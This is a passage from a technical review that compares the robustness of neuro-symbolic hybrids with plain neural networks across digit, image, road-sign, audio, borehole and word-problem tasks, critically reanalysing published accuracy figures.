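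Six of the ten tasks use handwritten digits. The system either adds the digits in two, three or five images, or counts how many of the images show a 3 or a 4. The other four tasks are sorting small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, identifying leaves, deciding whether a line joins two dots (a test called Pathfinder), and recognising spoken words.

The table gives percentages of correct answers. The figures for attacks and corruptions were calculated from the published clean accuracies and relative losses. Ranges cover hybrids with different values of $k$. Attack strength varies between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

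| Task | Clean: network | Clean: hybrid | Attack: network | Attack: hybrid | Corruption: network | Corruption: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 2 images | 98 | 99 | 91 | 94 | 61 | 73–79 |
| Sum, 3 images | 98 | 98 | 80 | 91 | 50 | 63 |
| Sum, 5 images | 28 | 96–97 | 0 | 86 | 12 | 50–51 |
| Count, 2 images | 99 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 89 | 93 |
| Count, 3 images | 99 | 99 | 89 | 94 | 83 | 89–90 |
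| Count, 5 images | 98 | 98–99 | 67 | 89–92 | 70 | 84–85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77 | 71–72 | 2 | 2–4 | 62 | 55–58 |
| Leaves | 86 | 81–85 | 35 | 18–26 | 60 | 56–62 |
| Pathfinder | 73 | 73 | 21 | 1–2 | not tested | not tested |
| Spoken words | 86 | 85–88 | 29 | 11–16 | not tested | not tested |

### Adding and counting digits

Counting 3s and 4s in five images gives the clearest comparison, because all the systems do it well on clean data, with accuracy of 97.5% for the network and 98.1% and 98.5% for the hybrids. An attack that could shift each pixel by about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale removed 31% of the network's accuracy but only 7% to 9% of the hybrids'. Corruptions such as fog and rotation removed 28% of the network's accuracy and 13% to 15% of the hybrids'. Blocked gradients might have weakened the attack on the hybrids, but they can't explain the corruption results, because adding fog to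 an image doesn't require a gradient.

These figures have no margins of error, but Richards and colleagues did give margins when they repeated some tasks with less training data. With a quarter of the data and three images, the network and the hybrid both counted correctly 97.8% of the time. The attack removed 12.0% of the network's accuracy and 7.5% of the hybrid's, and corruptions removed 16.3% and 13.3%, with margins of about one point or less. The hybrid's lead is smaller than with five images, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

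Sums of five digits don't show how much robustness the program adds, even though the hybrid's success looks greatest there. The network was right only 28% of the time on clean images, too low for a useful comparison. Very small and very large sums are rare in the training data, which makes the task hard to learn from examples, but the hybrid could learn it from data that weren't enough for the network. Sums of three digits are a fairer test, since the two versions are within half a point of each other on clean images. There the attack removed 18% of the network's accuracy and 7% of the hybrid's, and corruptions removed 48% and 35%.

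In one of the runs with less data, the network lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the hybrid but was still much less accurate. With 5% of the training data, corrupting the images reduced the network's accuracy on sums of three digits from 18% to 11%, a relative loss of 40%, and the hybrid's from 92% to 51%, a relative loss of 45%.

### Photographs, leaves and spoken words

For CIFAR-10, the hybrid's network predicts eleven concepts, such as "has wheels" and "has retractable claws", and a small knowledge base gives the combination for each class. This time relative loss flatters the hybrid. With $k = 1$, corruptions removed 18.6% of its accuracy and 19.6% of the network's. The accuracies under corruption are

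$$\text{hybrid: } 0.715 \times (1 - 0.186) \approx 0.58, \qquad \text{network: } 0.772 \times (1 - 0.196) \approx 0.62$$

The hybrid therefore made more errors than the network on both clean and corrupted photographs. Its confidence was also less reliable, differing from its accuracy by 16 to 18 points on average, compared with 13 for the network. This would matter if the system were meant to refuse when unsure. The knowledge base did not make up for missing data either. With 5% of the training images, the hybrid scored 30% and the network 41%.

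The design of the knowledge base helps explain this. Richards and colleagues looked for the fewest concepts that would distinguish the ten classes, which leaves almost no redundancy. A cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, and a car differs from a ship only in having wheels. Eight of the ten classes have a neighbour that differs in a single concept, so by Chen and Zhao's formula the system can't tolerate one wrong concept. Some concepts are also hard or impossible to see. The knowledge base lists wheels for every aeroplane, but an aeroplane in flight has usually retracted them.

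The leaf task avoids the second problem because its concepts are the leaf's shape, margin and texture, which a photograph can show. The hybrids still did worse under attack. Every model failed completely at the usual strength, so the researchers reduced the attack to 2 steps per pixel. At that strength, the network had 35% accuracy and the hybrids had 18% to 26%. On corrupted leaves, the hybrid with $k = 5$ scored 62%, above the network's 60%, but the other two hybrids scored 56% and 58%. Reporting only $k = 5$ would mean choosing the setting by its test score.

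In the speech task, the network predicts which of 24 speech sounds fills each of up to six positions, and the program matches the sequence to one of 13 short words. An attack removed 66% of the plain network's accuracy and 81% to 87% of the hybrids'. The hybrid with $k = 20$ narrowed the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers from 6.5 points to 2.6, but the hybrid with $k = 3$ widened it to 11.2. The plain network and the hybrids used different loss functions, so the program may not be the only cause of these differences.

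### The Pathfinder shortcut

In Pathfinder, the hybrid's network predicts whether each of 1,024 pixels contains a dot and whether a line joins each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels. The program uses these predictions to determine whether the dots are connected. The training labels give only the final yes-or-no answer.

Both versions are right about 73% of the time on clean images. Richards and colleagues plotted the facts that the hybrid's network output and found that these had little to do with the picture. The network used a reasoning shortcut, marking the same small circuit in the same region of every image and switching one dot on or off to control the program's answer.

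The attack removed 97% to 99% of the hybrid's accuracy and 71% of the network's. Richards and colleagues connect the hybrid's greater weakness to the shortcut, which is plausible because an attacker needs to flip only one dot. But the leaf and speech hybrids were also more vulnerable than their networks, and nobody reported a shortcut in those. The researchers don't give concept accuracy for any of the tasks, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from shortcuts and how much from the hybrid design.

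### More objects than in training

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested a change that ought to suit a hybrid. The test images contain more objects than the training images, but the rule stays the same. In their system, VLC, a vision-language model lists the objects in an image, software converts the list into ones and zeros, and a logic circuit that exactly encodes the rule computes the answer. The main tests use Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters.

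The first of the three tasks is to add two handwritten numbers. The second, called XOR, is to decide whether a row of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The third is to decide whether all objects of the same shape in an image have the same colour. Training images have three objects, and test images have three, five or seven. For addition, these counts refer to the digits in each number, so an image contains six, ten or fourteen digits.

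Chen and colleagues compared VLC with the same vision-language model trained to answer directly, whose instructions stated the rule in words. They also tested two earlier systems that separate perception from reasoning. Prism passes the vision-language model's description of the image to a language model, which works out the answer. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls an object detector and the vision-language model. Each cell gives the percentages for three, five and seven objects.

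| System or measure | Addition | XOR | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to answer directly | 80 / 3 / 1 | 100 / 47 / 52 | 100 / 64 / 58 |
| Prism | 50 / 46 / 31 | 51 / 50 / 51 | 58 / 55 / 56 |
| ViperGPT | 20 / 2 / 0 | 86 / 45 / 43 | 97 / 91 / 85 |
| VLC, correct answers | 55 / 58 / 52 | 97 / 73 / 60 | 96 / 90 / 92 |
| VLC, all concepts correct | 54 / 58 / 52 | 97 / 65 / 49 | 91 / 73 / 62 |
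| VLC after concept training, correct answers | 86 / 68 / 53 | 100 / 91 / 84 | 100 / 99 / 97 |
| VLC after concept training, all concepts correct | 86 / 68 / 53 | 100 / 88 / 75 | 100 / 97 / 86 |

The directly trained model answers XOR questions about three digits almost perfectly, but does no better than chance with five or seven. It evidently learned a method that works only for three digits. VLC does better on all six test sets with extra objects, even without further training.

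Concept training improves VLC further, but it uses labels for every object in the training images, and the directly trained model didn't get those labels. A matched baseline would be the same model trained to list the objects and then answer in words. Without this training, VLC needs only five labelled examples in its instructions, so extra labels can't explain all of VLC's lead.

Prism and ViperGPT failed at different steps. Prism's vision-language model read all three XOR digits correctly in 97% of images, but Prism got only 51% of the answers right because its language model applied the rule badly. On addition, ViperGPT's language model, GPT-4o, wrote a correct program, but the object detector couldn't pick out the separate digits. A hybrid with correct rules can therefore do worse than a network. In the XOR task, replacing the circuit with a short Python program gave nearly the same results,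 so the type of symbolic component hardly mattered.

VLC's advantage also depends on the network it is compared with. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with InternVL3.5, a model with 8 billion parameters. On XOR with seven digits, the directly trained version scored 54% and VLC 87%. On seven coloured shapes, the two scored 97.7% and 98.0%, so a trained network can sometimes apply a rule to more objects than it saw in training. The largest model Chen and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and today's frontier models might benefit less from VLC.

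#### Why VLC still lost accuracy

The circuit makes no mistakes, so every wrong answer starts with a misidentified object. Chen and colleagues checked this by giving the circuit the true concepts, which produced 100% accuracy, and then flipping some of them at random. Their concept accuracy counts an image as correct only if every concept in it is correct.

Longer rows give the model more chances to make an error, but this explains only part of the fall in accuracy. After concept training, the model read all three XOR digits correctly in 99.8% of images. If errors are independent, that is 99.93% per digit, and the model should read seven digits correctly 99.5% of the time. It did so only 74.9% of the time, or about 96% per digit. The model must have read individual digits less accurately in longer rows, perhaps because it skipped or repeated some. From six digits to fourteen, the added digits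 account for nearly half of the fall. At its accuracy per digit with six digits, the model should read fourteen correctly 71% of the time, but it managed only 53%.

In XOR and coloured shapes, VLC gives more correct answers than correct readings, because some errors don't affect the answer. Scoring only the answers could therefore miss a large drop in the quality of perception. If the model misreads the digits 1, 0, 1 as 0, 1, 1, two digits are wrong but the number of 1s is still even. With coloured shapes, a single mismatched pair makes the answer "no", so misreading some other object usually makes no difference. With seven shapes and no concept training, VLC read 62% of images perfectly but answered 92% correctly. Errors in a sum rarely cancel, so the two figures for addition are almost identical.

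#### Changes in appearance

VLC's advantage shrinks when the number of objects stays the same and their appearance changes. Rotating each digit by 10 degrees lowered accuracy on addition from 80% to 64% for the directly trained model, from about 85% to 72% for VLC with concept training, and from 55% to 39% for VLC without it. So the directly trained model is the better choice for adding rotated digits unless the designer has concept labels. Shapes that were new to the models lowered accuracy from 100% to 73% for the directly trained model and from 100% to 81% for VLC with concept training. ViperGPT lost by far the largest share of its accuracy, falling from 20% to 0.6% on addition when the digits were coloured red or rotated slightly.

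On a driving test with 21 concepts, concept training raised the share of images with every concept correct from 0% to 37% for familiar combinations of actions, and to 32% for new ones. VLC was the most accurate system in that comparison, but its perception is still too inaccurate for use in a car. VLC was also slower than the directly trained model, taking 202 seconds instead of 40 to process the 3,000 three-digit additions, partly because it has to process the five examples with every image.

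### A valid Sudoku grid can still be wrong

*FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) had already found that correct rules don't help much when a network can't read its input. Its system decides whether a grid of handwritten digits obeys the rules of Sudoku. A network trained on upright digits reads the grid, and a logic-based learner works out the rules from grids labelled valid or invalid. The researchers rotated the digits by 90 degrees in a growing share of the training and test data. The purely learned baselines used the same digit-reading network.

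On 4×4 grids, the hybrid did better than the baselines until 80% of the test data were rotated, even when the baselines had 100 times as much training data. On 9×9 grids, one baseline did about as well as the hybrid. It was a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) whose inputs included whether any digit was repeated in a row, column or box. This knowledge was therefore useful even when it wasn't expressed as logical rules.

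The hybrid could learn accurate rules even when much of its training data was misread, but it had much more difficulty applying them to rotated grids and misclassified most of the rotated 9×9 grids. Large grids are difficult even without rotation. The network read 99.27% of upright digits correctly, but at that rate it would read all 81 digits of a full grid correctly only 55% of the time.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a network's answer should not be treated as final when a problem has strict rules that are easy to check. In their design, a network proposes an answer, a symbolic checker tests it, and a conventional solver solves the problem if no answer from the network passes. Much of their evidence comes from Sudoku puzzles with typed clues. A system called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 clues, like those it was trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles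 with 17 to 34. AKOrN, a newer network, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles after generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each.

SATNet contains a relaxed form of logical solver and learns its rules from examples, so its collapse is evidence against learned rules more than against networks. There is little reason to use a network for typed puzzles, since a conventional solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest ones. A network becomes necessary when the clues are handwritten. NeurASP, another hybrid, uses a network to read the clues and a logic solver to fill in the grid. Kong and colleagues report that it satisfied 100% of constraints after 25 training examples, while a purely neural system needed 216,000 for comparable results on familiar puzzles. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because NeurASP is given the rules and the other system has to learn them, but they see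 this as the advantage of a hybrid.

The 100% figure applies to the clues as the network read them. Suppose the network reads every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1. Swapping two digits throughout a Sudoku grid never breaks a rule, so the solver returns a grid that satisfies every constraint but has 18 wrong cells. The checking procedure printed in the paper tests the rows, columns and boxes but not whether the answer keeps the given clues, so a system could output the same valid grid for every puzzle and always pass. Comparing the answer with the clues fixes this for typed puzzles, but for handwritten ones the comparison relies on the same network that may have misread them. Kong and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy together with how often answers break the rules, and the swapped digits show why both numbers are necessary.

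### Which tasks benefit

It may seem odd that a program for addition makes a system more robust, since it can't correct a misread digit. The results of Richards and colleagues suggest an explanation. For sums of two digits, the hybrid with $k = 3$ kept 95.5% of its accuracy under attack. If an attack has to fool at least one digit and each digit withstands it independently, the share kept for $n$ digits should be

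$$0.955^{\,n/2}$$

The table's predictions for the network and for counting use the same method, each starting from the result for two images. The hybrid figures are for $k = 3$.

| Task | System | Predicted share of accuracy kept | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 3 images | Hybrid | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Sum, 5 images | Hybrid | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Count, 5 images | Hybrid | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Sum, 3 images | Network | 88.2% | 81.9% |
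| Count, 5 images | Network | 87.0% | 68.6% |

Misread digits account for nearly all of the hybrid's loss. The network loses considerably more than the calculation predicts, and the difference grows with the number of images. This is probably because its final layers have learned an imperfect version of addition or counting, which gives the attack a second weak point. The program removes that weak point but leaves the digit reading as vulnerable as before.

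A hybrid should therefore gain most when the answer combines several inputs by a known rule that a network would struggle to learn. This fits the results for VLC, which gained most when the test images had more objects than the training images. In CIFAR-10, leaf identification and speech, the plain network has only one thing to recognise. Its final layers have no difficult rule to learn, so replacing those layers with a program removes little of the network's weakness. The program also depends on several concepts being right at once, which may give an attacker more targets.

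The training answers must also provide enough information about the concepts. A sum of two digits limits what each digit can be, and the same network reads every digit, so errors in one image tend to show up in many sums. In Pathfinder, a yes-or-no answer has to guide the learning of 3,008 separate facts, so the network can represent them with almost any code. VLC solves this problem with concept labels, which somebody has to provide.

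This explanation comes from comparing tasks that differ in many ways. A direct test would replace the program with a learned layer that receives only the digit probabilities. If that version were as robust as the hybrid, the benefit would come from reading each digit separately, and the program would add little.

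## Trials in traffic, industry and medicine

Most matched comparisons between hybrids and plain networks use digits, small photographs or puzzles. Researchers have also built systems for road signs, street sounds and boreholes with robustness as a stated aim. All the published results for these systems come from stored data, and there is no evidence that any of them has been deployed.

### Rules about traffic signs during training

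Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained a network on the 43 sign types in the German collection and penalised it for breaking rules about what the signs look like. The researchers appear to have written the rules themselves, as a list that gives each type's shape, fill colour, border colour, icon and category. The network has one output for the type of sign and smaller outputs for its attributes. Training minimises

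$$\text{total loss} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_{\text{logic}}\,L_{\text{logic}} + \lambda_{\text{semantic}}\,L_{\text{semantic}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification error and the $\lambda$ terms are weights. Let $p_{\text{class}}$ be the network's probability for a type of sign, and $p_j$ its probability for attribute $j$ of that type. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the logic term is

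$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log \min\Big(\frac{\prod_j p_j^{\,w_j}}{p_{\text{class}}},\; 1\Big)$$

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "stop", 0.8 to "octagon", 0.9 to "red" and 0.5 to the "STOP" icon, and every weight $w_j$ is 1. The product of the attribute probabilities is 0.36, its ratio to the probability of "stop" is 0.4, and the penalty is 0.92. The penalty is zero if the attributes together are at least as probable as the sign. After each pass through the data, the researchers raise $w_j$ for the attributes that the network gets wrong most often.

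The semantic term differs from the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues. It takes the set $S$ of sign types that share the right answer's attributes and penalises the network unless it spreads its confidence evenly over them:

$$L_{\text{semantic}} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \log \frac{1/|S|}{p_i}$$

One such set contains all eight speed limits. With $\lambda_{\text{semantic}} = 0.5$, the classification and semantic terms together are lowest when the network gives the right limit a probability of 71% and each of the other seven about 4%. So the semantic term makes the network less confident about which limit a sign shows. Label smoothing, a common training method that uses no rules, has much the same effect across all classes.

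The researchers attacked the network by changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while PGD takes many smaller ones within the same limit and is usually stronger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 97.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| Clean and FGSM images | 96.4 | 46.7 | 34.1 |
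| Clean and FGSM images, with rules | 98.2 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| Clean and PGD images | 7.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| Clean and PGD images, with rules | 98.5 | 65.8 | 56.0 |

Rules without adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD attacks by almost 6 points, and the researchers conclude that symbolic logic alone isn't enough. The rules seem to help a great deal when combined with adversarial training. PGD training alone raised accuracy under PGD attacks by 14 points, and adding the rules raised it by another 16.

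The 7.0% accuracy on clean images makes that comparison hard to trust. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a network that gets 7% of clean images right can't get more than 7% right under the strongest attack. The 39.7% accuracy under attack therefore means that the attack missed errors the network already made on clean images, or that something went wrong in training or testing. The researchers suggest that strong attacks distorted what the network learned about clean images. Adversarial training doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy this much, and it reduced it far less in the road-sign tests of Gürel and colleagues. Training here lasted only 10 passes through the data, which may have been too few for the baseline.

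The results for the pair trained on FGSM images are more believable, because both networks can recognize clean signs. Under PGD, adversarial training alone added 8.6 points and the rules added another 8.6. According to the paper's abstract, the combined method gains roughly three times as much as adversarial training alone, but for this pair it gains twice as much under PGD and 2.6 times as much under FGSM.

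Another warning sign is that a version trained with a budget of half the pixel range scored 74.0% under FGSM but 25.0% under PGD. If the test used the same budget and pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can label 74% of identical squares correctly. The paper also reports only one score per system, with no range, and doesn't give the number of PGD steps.

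Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the rules. The rules give the network each sign's attributes, which amounts to extra labels. A matched baseline would predict the same attributes with an ordinary loss and use label smoothing, but Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues don't report one. Their introduction also describes a symbolic module that flags contradictions in an attacked image, but the system they measured uses the rules only in the training loss.

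### Knowledge graphs for signs in another country

Two groups of researchers with members at Bosch trained networks on German road signs and tested them on foreign ones. Monka, Halilaj and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Visual Models using a Knowledge Graph as a Trainer*, built a small graph of German and Chinese signs from published road-sign standards, without looking at the test images. They then turned the graph into one vector of 300 numbers for each type of sign, so that signs with many shared properties have similar vectors. If $h$ is the vector for a class, $z_j$ the network's output for an image of that class and $z_k$ its output for each image in the same batch, training minimises

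$$-\log \frac{\exp(h \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(h \cdot z_k / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as images of stop signs move towards the stop-sign vector and other images move away from it. After this stage, the researchers add an ordinary classifier on top, and the graph plays no further part.

The graph raised accuracy by 0.8 points on German road signs and 7.1 points on Chinese ones, compared with the same network under ordinary training. A test on everyday objects suggests that most of such a gain does not need a graph. The researchers trained on photographs and tested on drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects. Ordinary training scored 20.6% and the graph 30.0%. Vectors computed from ordinary text, which do not need an expert to write them, scored 27.4%. Similar training with no outside knowledge scored 26.0%. The graph therefore added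 between 2.6 and 4 of the 9.4 points. There is no text-vector comparison for road signs because the text vectors had no entries for the individual types of sign.

Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Visual Representation Learning with Multi-modal Prior Knowledge for Image Classification*, used a larger graph that experts built, and added artificial images of shapes, colours and symbols. Their method represents each item in the graph as a cloud of points (a normal distribution) and each relation as a shift. If an image shows a triangular sign, the image's vector plus the "has the shape of" shift should land in the "triangle" cloud. Training adds a penalty for missing the right clouds to the ordinary classification loss. They trained on German signs and tested on the 25 of those types that also appear in the Chinese collection and the 36 that also appear in a Russian one. The table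 gives percentages of correct answers.

| Training | German | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.9 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| With artificial images | 98.9 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| With the graph | 99.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| With both | 99.3 | 74.8 | 80.1 |

This is one of the better-controlled trials, since it separates the effect of the graph from that of the extra images. Neither had much effect alone, but together they raised accuracy on Russian signs by 7.3 points. A plausible reason is that the network can't connect a picture of a bare triangle to any road sign without the graph. Removing shape from the graph lowered accuracy the most, to 74.7% on Russian signs, and removing colour lowered it the least.

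The experts knew about this change in advance. The graph has separate entries for German, Chinese and Russian signs, and colours differ between countries. Chinese warning signs, for example, are yellow where German ones are white. The same knowledge could be used to recolour the German training images, which would be a useful baseline. The trial also leaves out signs that exist in only one country, so it doesn't test the harder case in which a familiar shape means something new.

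Average accuracy hides some serious failures. On Chinese images, the plain network never recognised a pedestrian-crossing sign. The graph-trained network found 66% of them, but more than 90% of its "pedestrian crossing" labels were wrong. It also found 98% of stop signs, but more than half of its "stop" labels were wrong.

Large pre-trained models are the other obvious competitor. On the artistic versions of everyday objects, the method of Zhou and colleagues scored 41.4%. A plain network scored 25.5%, or 36.9% with the artificial and sketch images alone. CLIP, with only a simple classifier added, scored 90.6%. CLIP did less well on road signs, scoring 73.5% on Chinese signs and 60.0% on Russian ones. Adding the graph raised the Russian score to 67.8% but left the Chinese score almost unchanged at 73.0%. The case for a graph therefore looks stronger for specialised images that pre-training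 covers badly.

### Detecting events in sound recordings

Complex event processing software monitors a stream of simple events, such as sounds, and uses rules to define which combinations matter. For example, a city might want an alert when a microphone picks up a siren shortly after children playing. In *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream*, Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2021) use a neural network to classify each second of sound into one of ten types and a DeepProbLog program to look for patterns. In their tests, an event occurs when the same sound appears twice within a window of two to five seconds.

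The network learns only from event labels. According to *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (2020), labelling each second of a large audio collection is practically infeasible, but marking the start and end of an event is much easier. Training on final answers often leads to reasoning shortcuts, but here every type of sound has its own event label. A network that swapped sirens and drilling would get those labels wrong, so training discourages the swap.

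The researchers' stated aim was robustness to wrong training labels. They assembled streams from a public collection of city sounds and replaced a share of the event labels with random ones. Accuracy barely fell when 20% of the labels were randomised, but at 40% or more, some training runs succeeded and others did much worse. All the test recordings were unaltered, so the trial provides no evidence about how wind, traffic noise or a cheaper microphone would affect accuracy.

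The result also doesn't show that the rules made the system tolerant of wrong labels, because the researchers didn't train a purely learned system on the same labels. If the random replacements are spread evenly over ten events, some are right by chance, so 20% randomisation leaves 82% of the labels correct and gives each wrong event only 2%. Any method that follows the most common label for similar sounds has a good chance of coping with that. An attack that relabelled every siren as drilling would be harder to resist, because the most common label for siren sounds would then be wrong.

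Longer windows reduced accuracy more than moderate label noise did. With correct training labels, accuracy fell from 87% for a two-second window to 64% for a five-second one. The researchers attribute this drop to longer windows containing more sounds, any of which the network may misclassify.

Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *DeepProbCEP*, extended the system to images as well as sound and considered several kinds of deliberate mislabelling. They name two rivals: a purely neural approach, and Neuroplex, a hybrid in which one network imitates the rules. They claim better results than other leading approaches when training data are scarce, and robustness in different adversarial settings, which again means wrong labels. They also mention a demonstration with real street recordings, but don't explain how it worked. Such a demonstration shows that the software can process realistic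 sound, but doesn't test it with a live microphone.

### Learning to trust a predictor too much

Oil and gas companies lower instruments down boreholes to measure properties such as natural radiation and density, then infer the rock type at each depth. *GeoMind* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several sources of evidence to make this inference. A time-series network predicts the rock type, a search finds similar stretches of earlier wells, and a language model interprets the trends. A final stage, also a language model, resolves disagreements.

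The most explicit symbolic part is a check on the order of the layers. It uses a table of how often each type of rock follows another. If $N_{a \to b}$ counts the times that rock $b$ follows rock $a$ in the labelled training wells, $|C|$ is the number of rock types and $\lambda$ is a small constant, then

$$P(a \to b) = \frac{N_{a \to b} + \lambda}{\sum_{b'} N_{a \to b'} + \lambda\,|C|}$$

The system flags improbable jumps, and the final stage can take the warning into account or ignore it.

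Cheng and colleagues describe a failure that could affect any hybrid whose reasoning stage learns from another model's outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time-series network is right 98% of the time on the wells it was trained on but only 60% of the time on new wells, while a second source of evidence is right 70% of the time on both. If the reasoning stage is trained on the network's outputs for the training wells, it learns to follow the network, because those outputs contain few errors to correct. On new wells it still follows the network and is right 60% of the time, even though the second source would be right 70% of the time.

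The remedy is to train the reasoning stage on predictions for wells that the network hasn't seen. The researchers divide the training wells into groups, for example five. They train a temporary network on four groups, record its predictions for the fifth, and repeat until every well has predictions from a network that didn't train on it. Each time, they also rebuild the search index and the table of layer orders, because both could otherwise leak the held-out labels. They train the reasoning stage on the recorded predictions, then train the final network on all the wells.

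Splitting by well matters because neighbouring measurements from one borehole are so alike that a random split would still let the network memorise the answers. Held-out predictions contain realistic mistakes at a realistic rate, unlike the random flips that KEMLP's designers used. But they represent only the mistakes that the network makes on wells like those in the collection, so a designer who expects to use the system in a new region should hold out whole regions instead.

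Cheng and colleagues explain this failure convincingly but don't measure it. All their experiments include the remedy, so we can't tell how much accuracy it preserves.

They do test a change of region, by dividing the 11 wells in one public collection into three areas, training on two and testing on the third. The weighted F1 score of the time-series network alone fell from 0.345 on the usual split to 0.288, a relative loss of 17%. The full system's score fell from 0.374 to 0.333, a relative loss of 11%. The full system scored higher on both splits and lost less, although 11 wells are very few and 0.333 is still poor.

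The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of having more sources of evidence. On the usual split, a simple majority vote among the three predictors scored 0.362, which is 59% of the way from the network's score to the full system's. There is no majority-vote score for the unseen regions.

The test of the layer-order table is more informative because the researchers deliberately damaged the knowledge. Removing the check lowered F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 0.9 to 1.3 points on the four collections. Replacing the table with random probabilities lowered it by 1.7 to 2.3 points, so the table's content matters. But the table comes from the training labels, so we can learn little from this test about rules that a geologist would write. The table could also be misleading in a region with a different sequence of layers.

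The system takes 0.8 to 6.6 minutes per well, depending on the collection. The researchers argue that this is acceptable for offline analysis, where a wrong rock type can lead to costly drilling decisions. They tested the system on public records and don't report any company using it for such decisions.

### Military and medical claims

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a programme that funds hybrids meant to be robust and trustworthy enough for autonomous systems. Figures comparing one of its systems with a matched baseline on changed inputs are hard to find, as is evidence of use in the field. The programme therefore doesn't yet provide evidence for or against the claim that hybrids are more robust.

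The evidence from medicine is just as limited. An ontology could reject an impossible combination of diagnoses, but the example by Cima and colleagues used only toy classifiers. A useful trial would use scans from a new hospital or records with entry errors, and report how many wrong diagnoses the ontology caught and how many correct ones it rejected. No such figures have been published, and there is no evidence that such a check has protected patients in a working clinic. The same kinds of evidence are missing for ontologies that check classifiers in factories and chemical plants.

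### What the knowledge costs

None of these trials reports how many hours an expert spent, but the amount of knowledge in each system gives a rough idea. The last column of the table follows from how each system works.

| Trial | Knowledge | Where it came from | Work if the domain changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues | Attributes of 43 sign types | Apparently the researchers | Edit the list and retrain |
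| Monka and colleagues | 18 classes, 13 properties and 101 individual entries | Published road-sign standards | Extend the graph, recompute its vectors and retrain |
| Zhou and colleagues | 202 items and 5 relations, plus artificial images | Experts | Extend the graph, make new images and retrain |
| Roig Vilamala and colleagues | A 24-line program for sequences, plus the event patterns | The researchers; an expert in real use | Edit the patterns; retrain for new sounds |
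| Cheng and colleagues | 800 questions with answers, and the layer-order table | A language model (Gemini 3 Pro) and labelled wells | Label new wells, rebuild the table and probably retrain |

The event system by Roig Vilamala and colleagues is the easiest to update because its rules remain separate from the network. In Neuroplex, the network that imitates the rules must be retrained before users can fine-tune the system for changed rules. But the event system is slower than Neuroplex to train and use, mainly because of the computation that DeepProbLog requires.

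Experts could spend their time labelling photographs of road signs instead of building the graph. When Zhou and colleagues retrained their networks with five labelled images of each of the 58 types of Chinese sign, 290 images in all, the plain network scored 98.7% and the graph-trained one 98.9%. With one image of each type, the scores were 68.4% and 75.4%. On Russian signs, training with the graph still raised the score by 2.3 points with five images of each type.

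Monka and colleagues found a much larger advantage, 13.8 points, with the same number of Chinese images. But their graph-trained network reached only 88.1% with all 4,165 Chinese training images, well below the later plain network's result with 290. They had shrunk every photograph to 32 by 32 pixels without cropping to the sign, which may have left the plain network with more to gain from a graph. A graph may therefore add little for a manufacturer that can collect a few hundred local photographs, but it could add several points for one that must launch without any.

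## Language models paired with solvers, ontologies and knowledge graphs

In text, the small changes to test are new numbers, new wording and added sentences. The learned component is usually a language model, and researchers pair it with a symbolic component in two main ways. In the first, the model translates the problem into a program or logical formulas, and a solver (software that calculates or infers by fixed rules) works out the answer. In the second, the model answers in ordinary language, and an ontology or knowledge graph supplies facts for the answer or checks its statements.

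### One word problem, changed three ways

The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the first design as translating a problem and then calling a solver. Four systems from 2022 and 2023 established this design. In PAL, the model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it. Logic-LM uses several formal languages, each with its own solver. LINC translates each problem into first-order logic several times, so that one bad translation doesn't necessarily decide the answer. In SatLM, the model states only the conditions that the answer must meet, and the solver finds the steps.

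A problem from GSM-Symbolic, slightly shortened, shows how PAL works. Mike has 5 pen pals and gives up 2 of them. Each of the others sends him 2 letters a week, each 5 pages long, and he responds in kind. He writes a page in 6 minutes. How many hours a week does he spend writing? A correct program computes

$$\text{friends} = 5 - 2 = 3, \qquad \text{pages} = 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 30, \qquad \text{hours} = \frac{30 \times 6}{60} = 3$$

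If the problem is changed so that Mike has 4,817 pen pals and needs 7 minutes a page, the program keeps its form and the interpreter returns 5,617.5 hours, whereas a model that multiplies in plain text has more chances to make a mistake. That is more hours than there are in a week, but tests that insert large random numbers do produce such problems.

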